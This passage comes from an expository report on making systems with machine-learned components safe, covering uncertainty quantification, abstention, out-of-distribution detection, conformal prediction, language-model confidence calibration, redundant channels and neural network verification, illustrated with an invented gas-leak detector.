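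For a neural network, Löhr and colleagues count how many training examples resemble the new input, as measured by the network's internal representation. The fewer there are, the wider the set. (This also makes the method useful for flagging unfamiliar inputs.) The final prediction $\tilde p$ is the one with the smallest expected loss above the threshold $v$ under the least favorable distribution $q$ in the set $Q$:

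$$\tilde p = \arg\min_{p}\; \max_{q \in Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim q}\big[\max(\ell(p, Y) - v,\, 0)\big]$$

Here $\ell(p,Y)$ is the loss from predicting $p$ when the outcome is $Y$.

They show the difference in a simulated driving task. A short route crosses three hazardous cells of a grid and ends in a crash on about 27 percent of drives, yet it earns a higher average reward than a safe detour. A program that maximized the average reward always took the short route. One that minimized CVaR using the single best estimate drove into the hazard until its data included crashes, because until then it estimated the danger as zero. After that, it took the detour. Each hazardous cell has about a 10 percent chance of causing a crash, so ten observations of a cell include no crash 35 percent of the time. The program with a credal set always took the detour and never crashed.

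In a second test, a network classified medical images that the researchers had degraded to five levels of severity. The credal method matched or beat the other risk-averse methods on CVaR throughout. Its average loss was slightly higher on clean images and lower on badly degraded ones.

The cost of caution depends on how wide the range of possible probabilities is. Suppose a plant gets ten readings a year that each have the same probability of a leak, somewhere between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$. A missed leak costs as much as 10,000 false shutdowns, so the plant shuts down for every reading to be safe. If the lowest probability is right, the ten shutdowns prevent expected losses equal to the cost of one shutdown, and the company loses the cost of nine shutdowns a year. If the highest is right, they prevent expected losses equal to the cost of 100 shutdowns, and the company gains the cost of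 90. If these are the only two possible values, the shutdowns save money on average when the highest has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being right.

A Bayesian would object that anyone who can state this chance can average the two probabilities and doesn't need a set. This is correct, but the engineers may have no basis for choosing between 1 in 11 and 1 in 100. With the set, they don't have to make up a number, but the decision then depends only on the worst value. When there is almost no evidence, the set contains nearly every probability, and a plant that follows the rule would shut down on every unfamiliar reading.

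### Limiting a risk that nobody can estimate

For some hazards, it is better to change the system so that the estimate matters less. The American aviation rule that no single failure may lead to catastrophe is an example of this approach.

In the storage tank example, the 95 percent interval for the shape includes everything from the pressure never reaching 20 bar to it doing so once in 69 years. Suppose the company adds a relief valve that releases gas safely at 15 bar. The tank then bursts only if the pressure would have reached 20 bar and the valve fails. Even at the highest of these rates, the company meets its limit of one burst in 10,000 years if the valve fails at most once in about 144 demands. Engineers can check this with bench tests of such valves, and about 430 successes without a failure would be enough. No test of comparable length could have determined the shape of the pressure's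 tail. The calculation assumes that whatever causes the high pressure doesn't also block the valve.

Limiting the size of a loss matters most when the tail is heavy. If the company stored so little gas that no leak could cost more than $10 million, its expected cost per leak would fall by 30 percent in the heavy-tailed example but by less than 0.01 percent in the thin-tailed one. The company would also no longer need to estimate how often $100 million leaks occur.

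Limits have drawbacks, such as more frequent deliveries to a smaller store, and it is hard to tell whether the benefits justify them without estimating how likely and how large extreme events are. Engineers also cannot limit a hurricane's wind speed. They can only limit the damage, for example by keeping hazardous plants off exposed coasts, and people who already live there still need a good forecast.

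## Getting the model to signal when it is unsure

Engineers can reduce the harm from a model's errors by letting the model decide only the cases it handles well and leaving the rest to a person or a simpler system. Withholding an answer this way is called abstention. The National Academies want learned components to measure their uncertainty for each input, so that low uncertainty guarantees high accuracy and high uncertainty triggers precautions.

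### Trading handovers for errors

To abstain, a system needs an uncertainty score $u(x)$ for each input $x$ and a threshold $t$. It hands over every input that scores above $t$ and keeps the rest. Two quantities describe the result:

$$\text{share handed over} = P\big(u(x) > t\big) \qquad \text{error rate on kept cases} = P\big(h(x) \neq y \mid u(x) \le t\big)$$

Lowering the threshold makes the system hand over more cases, but this reduces the error rate on the cases it keeps only if the model's mistakes tend to have high scores. If the scores are unrelated to the mistakes, that error rate stays the same however many cases the system hands over.

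For a leak detector, the error rate should count only leaks, because normal readings would otherwise swamp them. Suppose the invented detector misses ten leaks in 1,000 when it works alone, ten times its limit, and has a good uncertainty score:

| Share of readings handed over | Readings for the operator, per plant per day | Leaks neither reported nor handed over, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
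| 0.1% | 1.4 | 5 |
| 1% | 14 | 1 |
| 10% | 144 | 0.5 |

Handing 1 percent of readings, or 14 a day, to the operator brings the detector to its target if the operator recognizes every leak among them. If the operator overlooks one in ten of those leaks, the total rises to 1.9 missed leaks in 1,000. If the score were useless, handing over the same number of readings would still leave 9.9 missed leaks in 1,000.

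Operators at each plant would have only fourteen readings a day to check, but almost none of them would be leaks. The 200 plants would hand over about 1.05 million readings a year and catch one extra leak every five or six years, so operators would check about 5.8 million readings for each extra leak caught. The work may be easier to justify by the false alarms it prevents. Each plant has 526 false shutdowns a year, and an operator could prevent many of them if there were time to check the reading first.

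### Confidence, disagreement and Bayesian approximations

The simplest uncertainty score comes from the model's own output. A classifier calculates a number $z_k$ for each possible label $k$ and converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The system hands over an input when the largest probability is too low. This works fairly well for borderline cases between known labels. But the formula only compares the known labels with each other, so an input that fits none of them can still get a probability near one. If the hypothetical detector's number for "normal" exceeds its number for "leak" by 5, the probability of "normal" is 99.3 percent. For a more unusual reading in the same direction, a network that extrapolates in a straight line might give a difference of 10, which would raise the probability to 99.995 percent.

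*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that confidence scores measure doubt about which label is right, not doubt about whether the input is of a familiar kind. A model trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them. Conversely, a familiar kind of photograph gets a low confidence score if it contains objects with two different labels.

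A second approach is to train several copies of a model, often five, and measure how much their outputs differ. This group is called an ensemble, and its members can diverge on unfamiliar inputs.

Bayesian methods extend this idea by assigning a probability to every possible setting $\theta$ of the model's parameters, according to how well it fits the data and the prior. The exact calculation is too demanding for large networks, so developers approximate it. In one popular approximation, Monte Carlo dropout, they switch off random parts of a single network and run the same input through it perhaps 100 times. With either method, they can divide the uncertainty of the averaged prediction into two parts:

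$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x, \theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatory}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for an outcome that is certain, and $I$ measures how much the answer depends on the parameters. If two copies of the invented detector both put the probability of a leak at 50 percent, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatory. If one copy puts it at 99 percent and the other at 1 percent, the total is still 1 bit, but 0.92 bits of it are epistemic.

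Copies can also agree on a wrong answer, as the 50 image classifiers described earlier often did. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) found a milder version of this problem in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. They tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, for example by predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data. Each method gave a range that should contain the true value 95 percent of the time. Under such severe shifts, an ensemble's ranges contained it only 60 percent of the time. The ranges did tend to be wider where the errors were larger, so they were better at showing which predictions were less reliable than at showing how large the errors could be.

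More familiar training data can make epistemic uncertainty less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. As the training set grows, fewer parameter settings fit it, so epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero even for inputs unlike anything in the data. Li and colleagues observed this in a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. With enough training images, its Bayesian version detected unfamiliar images hardly better than an ordinary classifier did.

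### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Other methods ask directly whether an input resembles the training data. Most use the network's features, the numbers $e(x)$ it calculates just before its output. A common score is the distance from these features to the average features $\mu_c$ of the nearest class $c$, adjusted by a matrix $\Sigma$ for how much the features normally vary:

$$u(x) = \min_c\, \big(e(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(e(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

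This distance can fail because a network learns only the features it needs for its task. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the distance could separate dogs from the familiar classes. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network had never needed to distinguish cats from dogs. Similarly, if a leak detector could recognize the leaks in its training data without using humidity, it may give a damp reading the same features as a dry one.

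Several obvious fixes also have problems. Developers can train the model to be uncertain on a set of strange examples, but in one of Li and colleagues' experiments this reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by over 10 percent. They can also add a class for "anything else", but the model mainly assigns to it things that resemble the examples used to train that class. A model that learned this class from cups and skyscrapers recognized bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which resembled the porcupines among its familiar classes. Larger models trained on more varied data help, though slowly.

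Benchmarks usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 percent of familiar images, then measure the share of unfamiliar images it also accepts. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, collected 655 images that people had wrongly assigned to one of the 1,000 classes in a standard test set. With one strong classifier, the best of 21 detectors for each collection accepted 1.2 percent of the unfamiliar images in a collection of plants, 16.9 percent in a recent, carefully checked collection and 65 percent in the new one. Every tested combination of model and detector accepted at least 51 percent of the new images.

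These images are unusually hard, since each had already fooled a person into choosing a known class. They still matter for safety, because dangerous unfamiliar inputs often look ordinary. More encouragingly, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that a model comparing images with text accepted only 6 percent of the unfamiliar objects when it was given their correct names. The model's features were therefore good enough, but someone had to know which unfamiliar objects to expect.

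Accepting only 95 percent of familiar readings would also be impractical for the invented plants, because the other 5 percent would send each operator 72 readings a day. Raising that percentage lets more unfamiliar inputs through. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which tests detectors on a dataset of 3.1 million images, reports that existing methods struggle at the 95 percent setting and even more at 99 percent. In a task involving almonds, the detector with the best average result wrongly accepted 93.4 percent of the images of rye flakes at the 95 percent setting.

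### When detection is possible at all

No detector can separate familiar and unfamiliar inputs perfectly if the two kinds overlap. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proved that learning to separate them can be impossible even without overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that this holds even with no fixed limit on the number of training examples. Any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and the data don't show whether inputs in a gap are familiar or unfamiliar.

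Detection becomes learnable under further assumptions. One is that every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance $\tau$ from all familiar ones. A detector can then accept whatever lies within $\tau$ of a training example and reject everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. Detection is also learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap and the probability density of one kind changes smoothly. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data often have such properties. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

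An engineer has to decide whether the assumptions hold for a particular plant, and the National Academies see a basic limit on doing so. Developers can test a detector on novelties they kept out of training and extrapolate how its error rate falls as it learns from more of them. The result is valid only if the known novelties are representative of future ones, which nobody can check before deployment. Collecting novelties for such tests is also paradoxical, because developers will usually want to train on the ones they have, which means those are no longer novel.

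Checking stated operating conditions is easier. If the gas company has tested its detector only above −10 °C, a thermometer can trigger a handover on colder days. Such a check doesn't help when each measurement is in its usual range but no longer means the same thing, for instance because a sensor has aged.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's outputs into ranges or sets of answers with a guaranteed error rate. It works with any model and requires no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution. Suppose a model estimates the pressure in one of the invented company's tanks:

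1. The engineers set aside $n$ measured cases that played no part in training, called the calibration set.
2. For each case they calculate a score that measures how wrong the model was, such as $s_i = |y_i - h(x_i)|$.
3. They choose a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, sort the scores and take the one in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. This score is the quantile $\hat q$.
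4. For a new input $x$, they report the range from $h(x) - \hat q$ to $h(x) + \hat q$.

With 99 calibration cases and a tolerated error rate of 5 percent, $k$ is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.4 bar and the model estimates 12 bar, the range is 11.6 to 12.4 bar. The guarantee is

$$P\big(y \in [\,h(x)-\hat q,\; h(x)+\hat q\,]\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The proof requires only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ positions in the ranking, so it is among the $k$ smallest with probability at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$.

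For a leak detector, the score can be one minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. The method then reports every label whose score is at most $\hat q$. If it reports both "leak" and "normal", the system passes the reading to a person.

The guarantee holds on average over cases, not for each one. Leaks are so rare that a detector that always reports the single label "normal" satisfies it even when the permitted error rate is $10^{-6}$. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) notes that ranges of fixed width tend to be too narrow for hard cases and too wide for easy ones. Better scores can adapt the width, but according to Lawal and colleagues, no method with finite data can guarantee the error rate separately for every input.

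The company can guarantee the average over leaks by calibrating on leaks alone, but then the second limit, the number of examples, applies. If $\alpha$ is below $1/(n+1)$, position $k$ lies beyond the last score and the range becomes infinite. An error rate of $10^{-6}$ therefore requires 999,999 calibration cases. The 200 plants produce that many normal readings in three and a half days, but they would take 50,000 years to produce that many leaks. With its 200 recorded leaks, the company can guarantee at best one miss in 201. The target of one in 1,000 requires 999 leaks, which would take 50 years to collect.

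The conformal guarantee requires 50 years of leaks, rather than the 150 required by the rule of three, because it is weaker. It holds only on average over the calibration sets the company might have collected. With 999 independent leaks, $\hat q$ is the largest score, and there is a 37 percent chance that the detector's actual miss rate is above one in 1,000. To reduce this chance to 5 percent, the company needs about 3,000 leaks, the same number as under the rule of three.

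The guarantee can also force the system to hand over a huge number of readings. With 999 calibration leaks, the system must treat a reading as a possible leak whenever its leak probability is at least as high as the lowest one among those leaks. That threshold would be very low if the model gave even one of them a leak probability close to that of a normal reading.

### What distribution shift does to the guarantee

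When conditions change, the calibration cases and new cases are no longer exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that if the old and new distributions differ by at most $\rho$ in the probability they give to any event, the guarantee falls from $1-\alpha$ to $1-\alpha-\rho$. If $\rho$ is 1 percent, a 10 percent limit on the error rate rises only to 11 percent, but a 0.1 percent limit rises to 1.1 percent, eleven times higher. The actual loss can be much smaller. In *C-GRPO* (2026), a language model was calibrated on one set of mathematics problems, and its results on very different questions stayed well above the theoretical minimum.

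In the engineering benchmark, Lawal and colleagues set a tolerated error rate of 5 percent. Without a shift, the ranges from all the conformal methods contained the true value at least 94.6 percent of the time on every dataset. Under severe shifts, the average rate at which ranges contained the true value fell to between 40 and 75 percent across the 11 methods that always gave a range, conformal or not. On one dataset, some methods avoided errors by giving ranges twice as wide as the whole span of true values, too wide to be useful.

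One of the datasets closely resembles the gas company's problem. Low-cost sensors measured carbon monoxide beside an Italian road in 2004 and 2005, next to an accurate reference instrument. Models trained on data from before December then predicted the concentration through the winter. In each month from December to March, one conformal method's prediction ranges contained the true concentration in 86 to 93 percent of hours, while a Bayesian method's ranges contained it in only 69 to 74 percent. For each type of measurement, at most 1.6 percent of winter readings fell outside the range recorded before December, so a simple range check would have flagged very few of them.

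Some of the lost reliability can be recovered. Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions, using the ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

Under milder shifts, weighting raised how often the ranges contained the true value from 91 to 95 percent overall, and from 83 to 92 percent in the worst subgroup. Under severe shifts, the method gave an infinite range for 85 percent of cases, which amounts to abstaining and is the right response when the calibration data contain nothing similar. But on the concrete data, it gave finite ranges for 3 percent of cases, and only 67 percent of those ranges contained the true value. Weighting also can't correct for a changed relationship between readings and gas, as in an aging sensor, because the ratio used for weighting depends only on the readings.

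Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, use unlabeled data from the new conditions and have the model label it provisionally. They prove a minimum reliability for shifts of limited size, but the method produces larger sets of answers. It would suit the gas company fairly well, since the company has plenty of new readings but few confirmed leaks. The company would still have to defend a limit on the size of the shift.

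A careless choice of calibration data can break the guarantee even when conditions stay the same. Using aircraft engine data, Lawal and colleagues calibrated a method on engines that the model had not seen in training. Its ranges contained the true remaining life of other unseen engines 96 percent of the time. When they instead calibrated it on other readings from the training engines, the figure fell to 90 percent. The gas company should therefore reserve whole plants for calibration.

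### How reliable is a language model's stated confidence?

A user can ask a language model for the probability that its answer is right, which requires no access to its internals. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 models with 200 multiple-choice questions. The two best models had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human tester's 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25 percent confidence. The Brier score also improves when a model answers more questions correctly, so the best models' scores don't show that their probabilities were right. One of Google's most recent models had the worst score, so newer models were not always better.

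The results are poorer on hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it gave at least a 50 percent chance of resolving. Its average stated chance on the 87 that qualified was 62 percent, but it resolved only nine, or 10 percent. This selection method probably exaggerates the gap, because choosing problems with high estimates favors overestimates. The model did succeed more often when its estimates were higher. It resolved four of the 17 conjectures with stated chances of at least 75 percent, compared with five of the other 70, but a user who kept only those 17 would still have seen 13 failures.

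Confident errors are common on more ordinary questions too. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined models from six laboratories. Of 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence, 120 were at about 80 percent or higher. A rule that handed over every answer below 80 percent would therefore have caught only about 28 percent of these errors, or about half under a provisional rescoring that accepted more answers as correct. For 123 answers that GPT-5.6-sol gave with at least 90 percent confidence, its stated confidence averaged 98.5 percent, but only 83 percent of the answers were right.

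A model's confidence in an answer also depends on how the user presents it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models gave an answer a higher probability when it was presented as their own than as the user's. For some wrong answers, the probability was near zero when the answer was attributed to the user and up to 60 percent when it was attributed to the model. Presenting a model's answer to it as someone else's may therefore be an easy way to reduce overconfidence.

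A model with useful confidence estimates may still fail to abstain when it should. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) finds that a model's stated confidence and its internal probabilities each help predict when it will decline to answer. But *I-CALM* (2026) cites evidence that models may not adjust this decision to how serious a mistake would be. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite a 2025 benchmark in which training models to reason could make them worse at abstaining. For safety-critical uses, it is therefore better to set the threshold for abstaining outside the model.

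Developers can partly correct a model's stated confidence by comparing it with past results. The National Academies describe simple corrections with one or two parameters, which need little data as long as the data resemble the cases the model will later handle. Such a correction might lower a stated confidence of 98.5 percent to 83 percent. It normally doesn't change how cases rank by confidence, so a wrong answer with high confidence still ranks above a correct answer with low confidence.

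This evidence supports using stated confidence to decide which answers a person should check first. If the limit is one missed leak in 1,000, a language model should not act alone even when its confidence is high, because the 17 percent error rate among the most confident answers is 170 times that limit. A plant's rare emergencies are also less likely than quiz questions to resemble the cases used to measure the error rate.

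## Designing the system so that a model's error does not cause an accident

A system can be far safer than its learned component, which will sometimes be wrong with high confidence even if it often hands over when it should. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. An object detector passes its results to a tracker, which keeps a record of objects from earlier images and drops one only after the detector misses it nine times in a row. A crash requires five more consecutive misses. If the detector missed the vehicle in 3 percent of images and its errors were independent, the chance of 14 misses in a row would be about $5 \times 10^{-22}$.

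But errors can share a cause. If low sun hides the vehicle during the whole approach once in 10,000 encounters, the chance of 14 misses in a row is at least $10^{-4}$, and the tracker does not reduce it. Most other ways to protect a system from its model have the same problem.

### Restricting where the model works

A system's operational domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. Engineers can define this domain to exclude conditions in which the model performs badly, for instance by limiting a driving system to freeways in daylight and good weather. A person or another system then has to do the job in all other conditions.

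Suppose again that the gas-leak detector misses one leak in 10,000 in mild weather and one in 100 in hard frost. If 5 percent of leaks happen in hard frost, it misses about 0.6 leaks in 1,000 overall. If the company switches back to its old detector in hard frost, and that detector misses one leak in 50, the total rises to 1.1 in 1,000, which exceeds the limit of one in 1,000. Restricting the model to certain conditions therefore helps only if the plant has something better to use in the others. Shutting down the plant in every hard frost would work, but the company would lose a lot of production.

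The system also has to detect when it is leaving the domain. A thermometer can detect frost, but a car may need a learned component to detect fog. The National Academies point out that this component will make errors too. The component has to detect nearly every departure from the domain without constantly interrupting normal driving.

### Adding a second channel

A second detector can catch leaks that the first one misses. Suppose the invented company installs two channels, each with its own sensors and software, and shuts a plant down if either reports a leak. Each channel misses 3 percent of leaks, 30 times the limit of 0.1 percent. If their failures are independent, both miss the same leak with probability $0.03 \times 0.03 = 0.0009$, or 0.09 percent, which is just below the limit.

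Testing each channel separately also seems practical. By the rule of three, if a channel catches 100 leaks in a row, we can be 95 percent confident that it misses at most 3 percent of leaks. The 200 plants together have 100 leaks in five years, so multiplying the results for the two channels seems to remove the need for a 150-year test.

The multiplication is wrong if the channels sometimes fail for a shared reason, which engineers call common-cause failure. A power cut or a mislabeled set of training data could disable both. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that a share $\beta$ of each channel's failures, whose overall probability is $q$, always affects both:

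$$q_{\text{pair}} = \beta q + \big((1-\beta)q\big)^2$$

If 10 percent of failures are shared, the pair misses $0.003 + 0.027^2 = 0.0037$, or 0.37 percent of leaks, nearly four times the limit. Adding more channels with the same weakness would not bring the figure below 0.3 percent. Two channels could meet the limit only if at most about one failure in 280 were shared.

A test with 100 leaks can't show that so few failures are shared. Even if 10 percent are actually shared, there is a 69 percent chance that the two channels never miss the same leak in the test. To show directly that the pair misses no more than one leak in 1,000, the company again needs about 3,000 leaks and 150 years.

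Extra channels also add false alarms. If each channel causes 526 false shutdowns a year, two will cause about 1,050. The company could instead install three and shut down only when at least two agree. If the channels' errors were independent, this would reduce false shutdowns to fewer than two a year, but the system would miss 0.26 percent of leaks, and more if the channels had a common cause of failure.

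### Why separate channels fail on the same cases

Two channels can fail together even if nothing connects them, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose each of the invented channels misses 1 percent of leaks outside frost and 41 percent in frost, which makes 3 percent overall. Even if the channels err independently within each kind of weather, the chance that both miss a leak is

$$0.95 \times 0.01^2 + 0.05 \times 0.41^2 = 0.0085$$

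This is more than nine times the figure for independent failures. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, trace this explanation to a model by Eckhardt and Lee, and add that Littlewood and Miller later showed that the effect can also make joint failures less likely. If the second channel performs badly in gales instead of frost, and gales accompany a different 5 percent of leaks, the pair misses only 0.05 percent of leaks, which is less than if the channels failed independently.

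A second channel is therefore more useful if it is of a different kind, such as a microphone that picks up the hiss of escaping gas. Self-driving cars combine cameras, radar and laser scanners for the same reason, since sunlight that blinds a camera doesn't affect radar. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that the combination can still fail when software freezes or delays the data before the system merges them, or when bad weather coincides with a worn sensor.

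### Programs written by different people

Aviation and railway engineers have long tried to guard against software faults by having separate teams write the same program and comparing the outputs. In the best-known test of this idea, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a missile-defense program and told them not to discuss it. They then ran each program on a million random test cases.

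Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others forgot that three points can lie on a line in two different orders. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had been tested in earlier use.

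Popov and colleagues show that the experiment does not prove that writing several versions is useless, though people often cite it as proof. Pairs with one program from each university failed together about 30 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, but only 1/64 as often as the average single program failed. Neither ratio can safely be applied to another project. If both programs were 100 times more reliable, applying the first ratio would predict one joint failure in a billion cases, while applying the second would predict one in ten million.

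Butler and Finelli argue that at the failure rates aviation requires, no experiment can show that programs fail independently. Suppose each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, which is 1,000 times as often, engineers could test them for 100 years and would probably still see no joint failure. Experiments can refute independence for moderately reliable programs.

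### Do different AI models make the same errors?

AI has made it easy to produce separate versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems in place of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, against 115 expected. Many programs shared the same error, calculating the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

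Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 per million for single programs to 131 for groups of three that took a majority vote. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. However, voting does not help when two programs in a group share a fault, because they outvote the third.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Majority votes among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, the figure was below 30 percent.

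Models also share errors when they answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

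A vote among such models can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but voting could not identify which one. A protective system can catch some dangers that the majority misses by shutting down whenever any channel reports danger, as long as the plant can tolerate the false alarms.

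These studies mostly tested language models, so they don't show how many failures two leak detectors would share. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) did find correlated errors in models for images and tables of numbers. Two detectors trained on the same 200 leaks would lack the same examples, and it would be unwise to assume that they share only one failure in 280.

### A simple checker that can overrule the model

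Engineers can add a channel so simple that it may have no faults, rather than a second complex model. For example, a short program could shut the plant down whenever any sensor measures a gas concentration above a fixed limit, regardless of the model's output.

Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, explain why this helps with the arithmetic. It builds on earlier work by Littlewood and Rushby. Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one. The system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect, so

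$$P(\text{both fail}) \;\le\; P(\text{A fails}) \times P(\text{B is imperfect})$$

A's failure rate can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect because whether B is perfect does not change from one leak to the next. A's failure on a particular leak is therefore no evidence that B is imperfect. Two failure rates can't be multiplied in this way, because a leak that defeats one channel may also be hard for the other. The formula is cautious, since it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

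If the invented model misses 3 percent of leaks, the company meets its limit when the probability that the checker is imperfect, meaning that it could miss a dangerous leak, is at most one in 30. Engineers might well be 97 percent sure that ten lines of code correctly compare a number with a threshold. But even correct code misses a leak if wind carries the gas past every sensor, and it would be much harder to be 97 percent sure that this never happens with a dangerous leak.

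The engineers' estimates for the two channels can also be wrong for the same reason, such as a shared misunderstanding of how gas spreads. Burns and Littlewood argue that this is not a problem in the case they study, which is whether programs finish on time.

A safety checker must not rely on the model's own perception of its surroundings. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) notes that failed detections can severely impair a robot's safety control. If a robot's camera model misses a person, a checker that receives only the model's list of obstacles will approve a path through that person. The checker should also be able to order a shutdown but not cancel one, so that its own faults cause false alarms rather than missed hazards.

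### What formal verification can prove

Testing covers one input at a time, but a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many. For a network $h$, formal verification tries to establish that every input in a region $X$ leads to an output in an acceptable set $Y$:

$$\text{for all } x \in X:\quad h(x) \in Y$$

A hypothetical gas detector with a single artificial neuron raises the alarm when $3c - m$ exceeds 1, where $c$ is the gas concentration and $m$ the humidity, both scaled from 0 to 1. If $c$ is at least 0.8, the lowest possible value is $3 \times 0.8 - 1 = 1.4$, so the alarm sounds for every such reading. For a larger network, a verification program calculates limits like this layer by layer. The limits become looser with each layer, and when they are too loose to show whether the alarm always sounds, the program divides the range of inputs into parts and repeats the calculation for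 each. The number of parts can grow exponentially.

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a system that determines when unmanned aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), its original lookup tables took up more than two gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. Researchers replaced them with 45 small neural networks that together need about three megabytes. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons. It takes five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and selects among two left turns, two right turns and no turn.

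Researchers have studied whether the network commands a turn whenever another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports proofs for 177 input regions. In 125 of them, the network always gives the right advice, and in the other 52 it never gives certain kinds of wrong advice.

Whether two aircraft stay apart depends on how they move and on later advice, so good advice at each moment does not prove that they will. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) started from every kind of near-collision and calculated backwards, second by second, which earlier situations could lead to it. To make this manageable, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and another aircraft that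 flies straight. Even under these favorable conditions, they found cases in which the original networks led to a collision. They could prove the rounded system safe only with tighter limits on the aircraft's speed.

Trying to prove that a controller is safe can reveal faults that don't show up in its average performance. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes a controller that did very well on average but was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because unlikely gusts of wind could make it fail. The researchers discovered this only through verification.

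Verification programs can now handle much larger networks than those of ACAS Xu, at least for some questions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes VGG16, a 2014 image classifier with about 138 million parameters, among its test problems. Inclusion does not mean that the programs can prove every property of a network, and Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. The National Academies judged the methods to be orders of magnitude behind current perception models and saw no feasible way to extend them to large language models.

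Many verification methods analyze a network as if its arithmetic were exact, but the computer running it rounds numbers. Ladner and colleagues had to write special rules for cases so close to a boundary that rounding could change the result.

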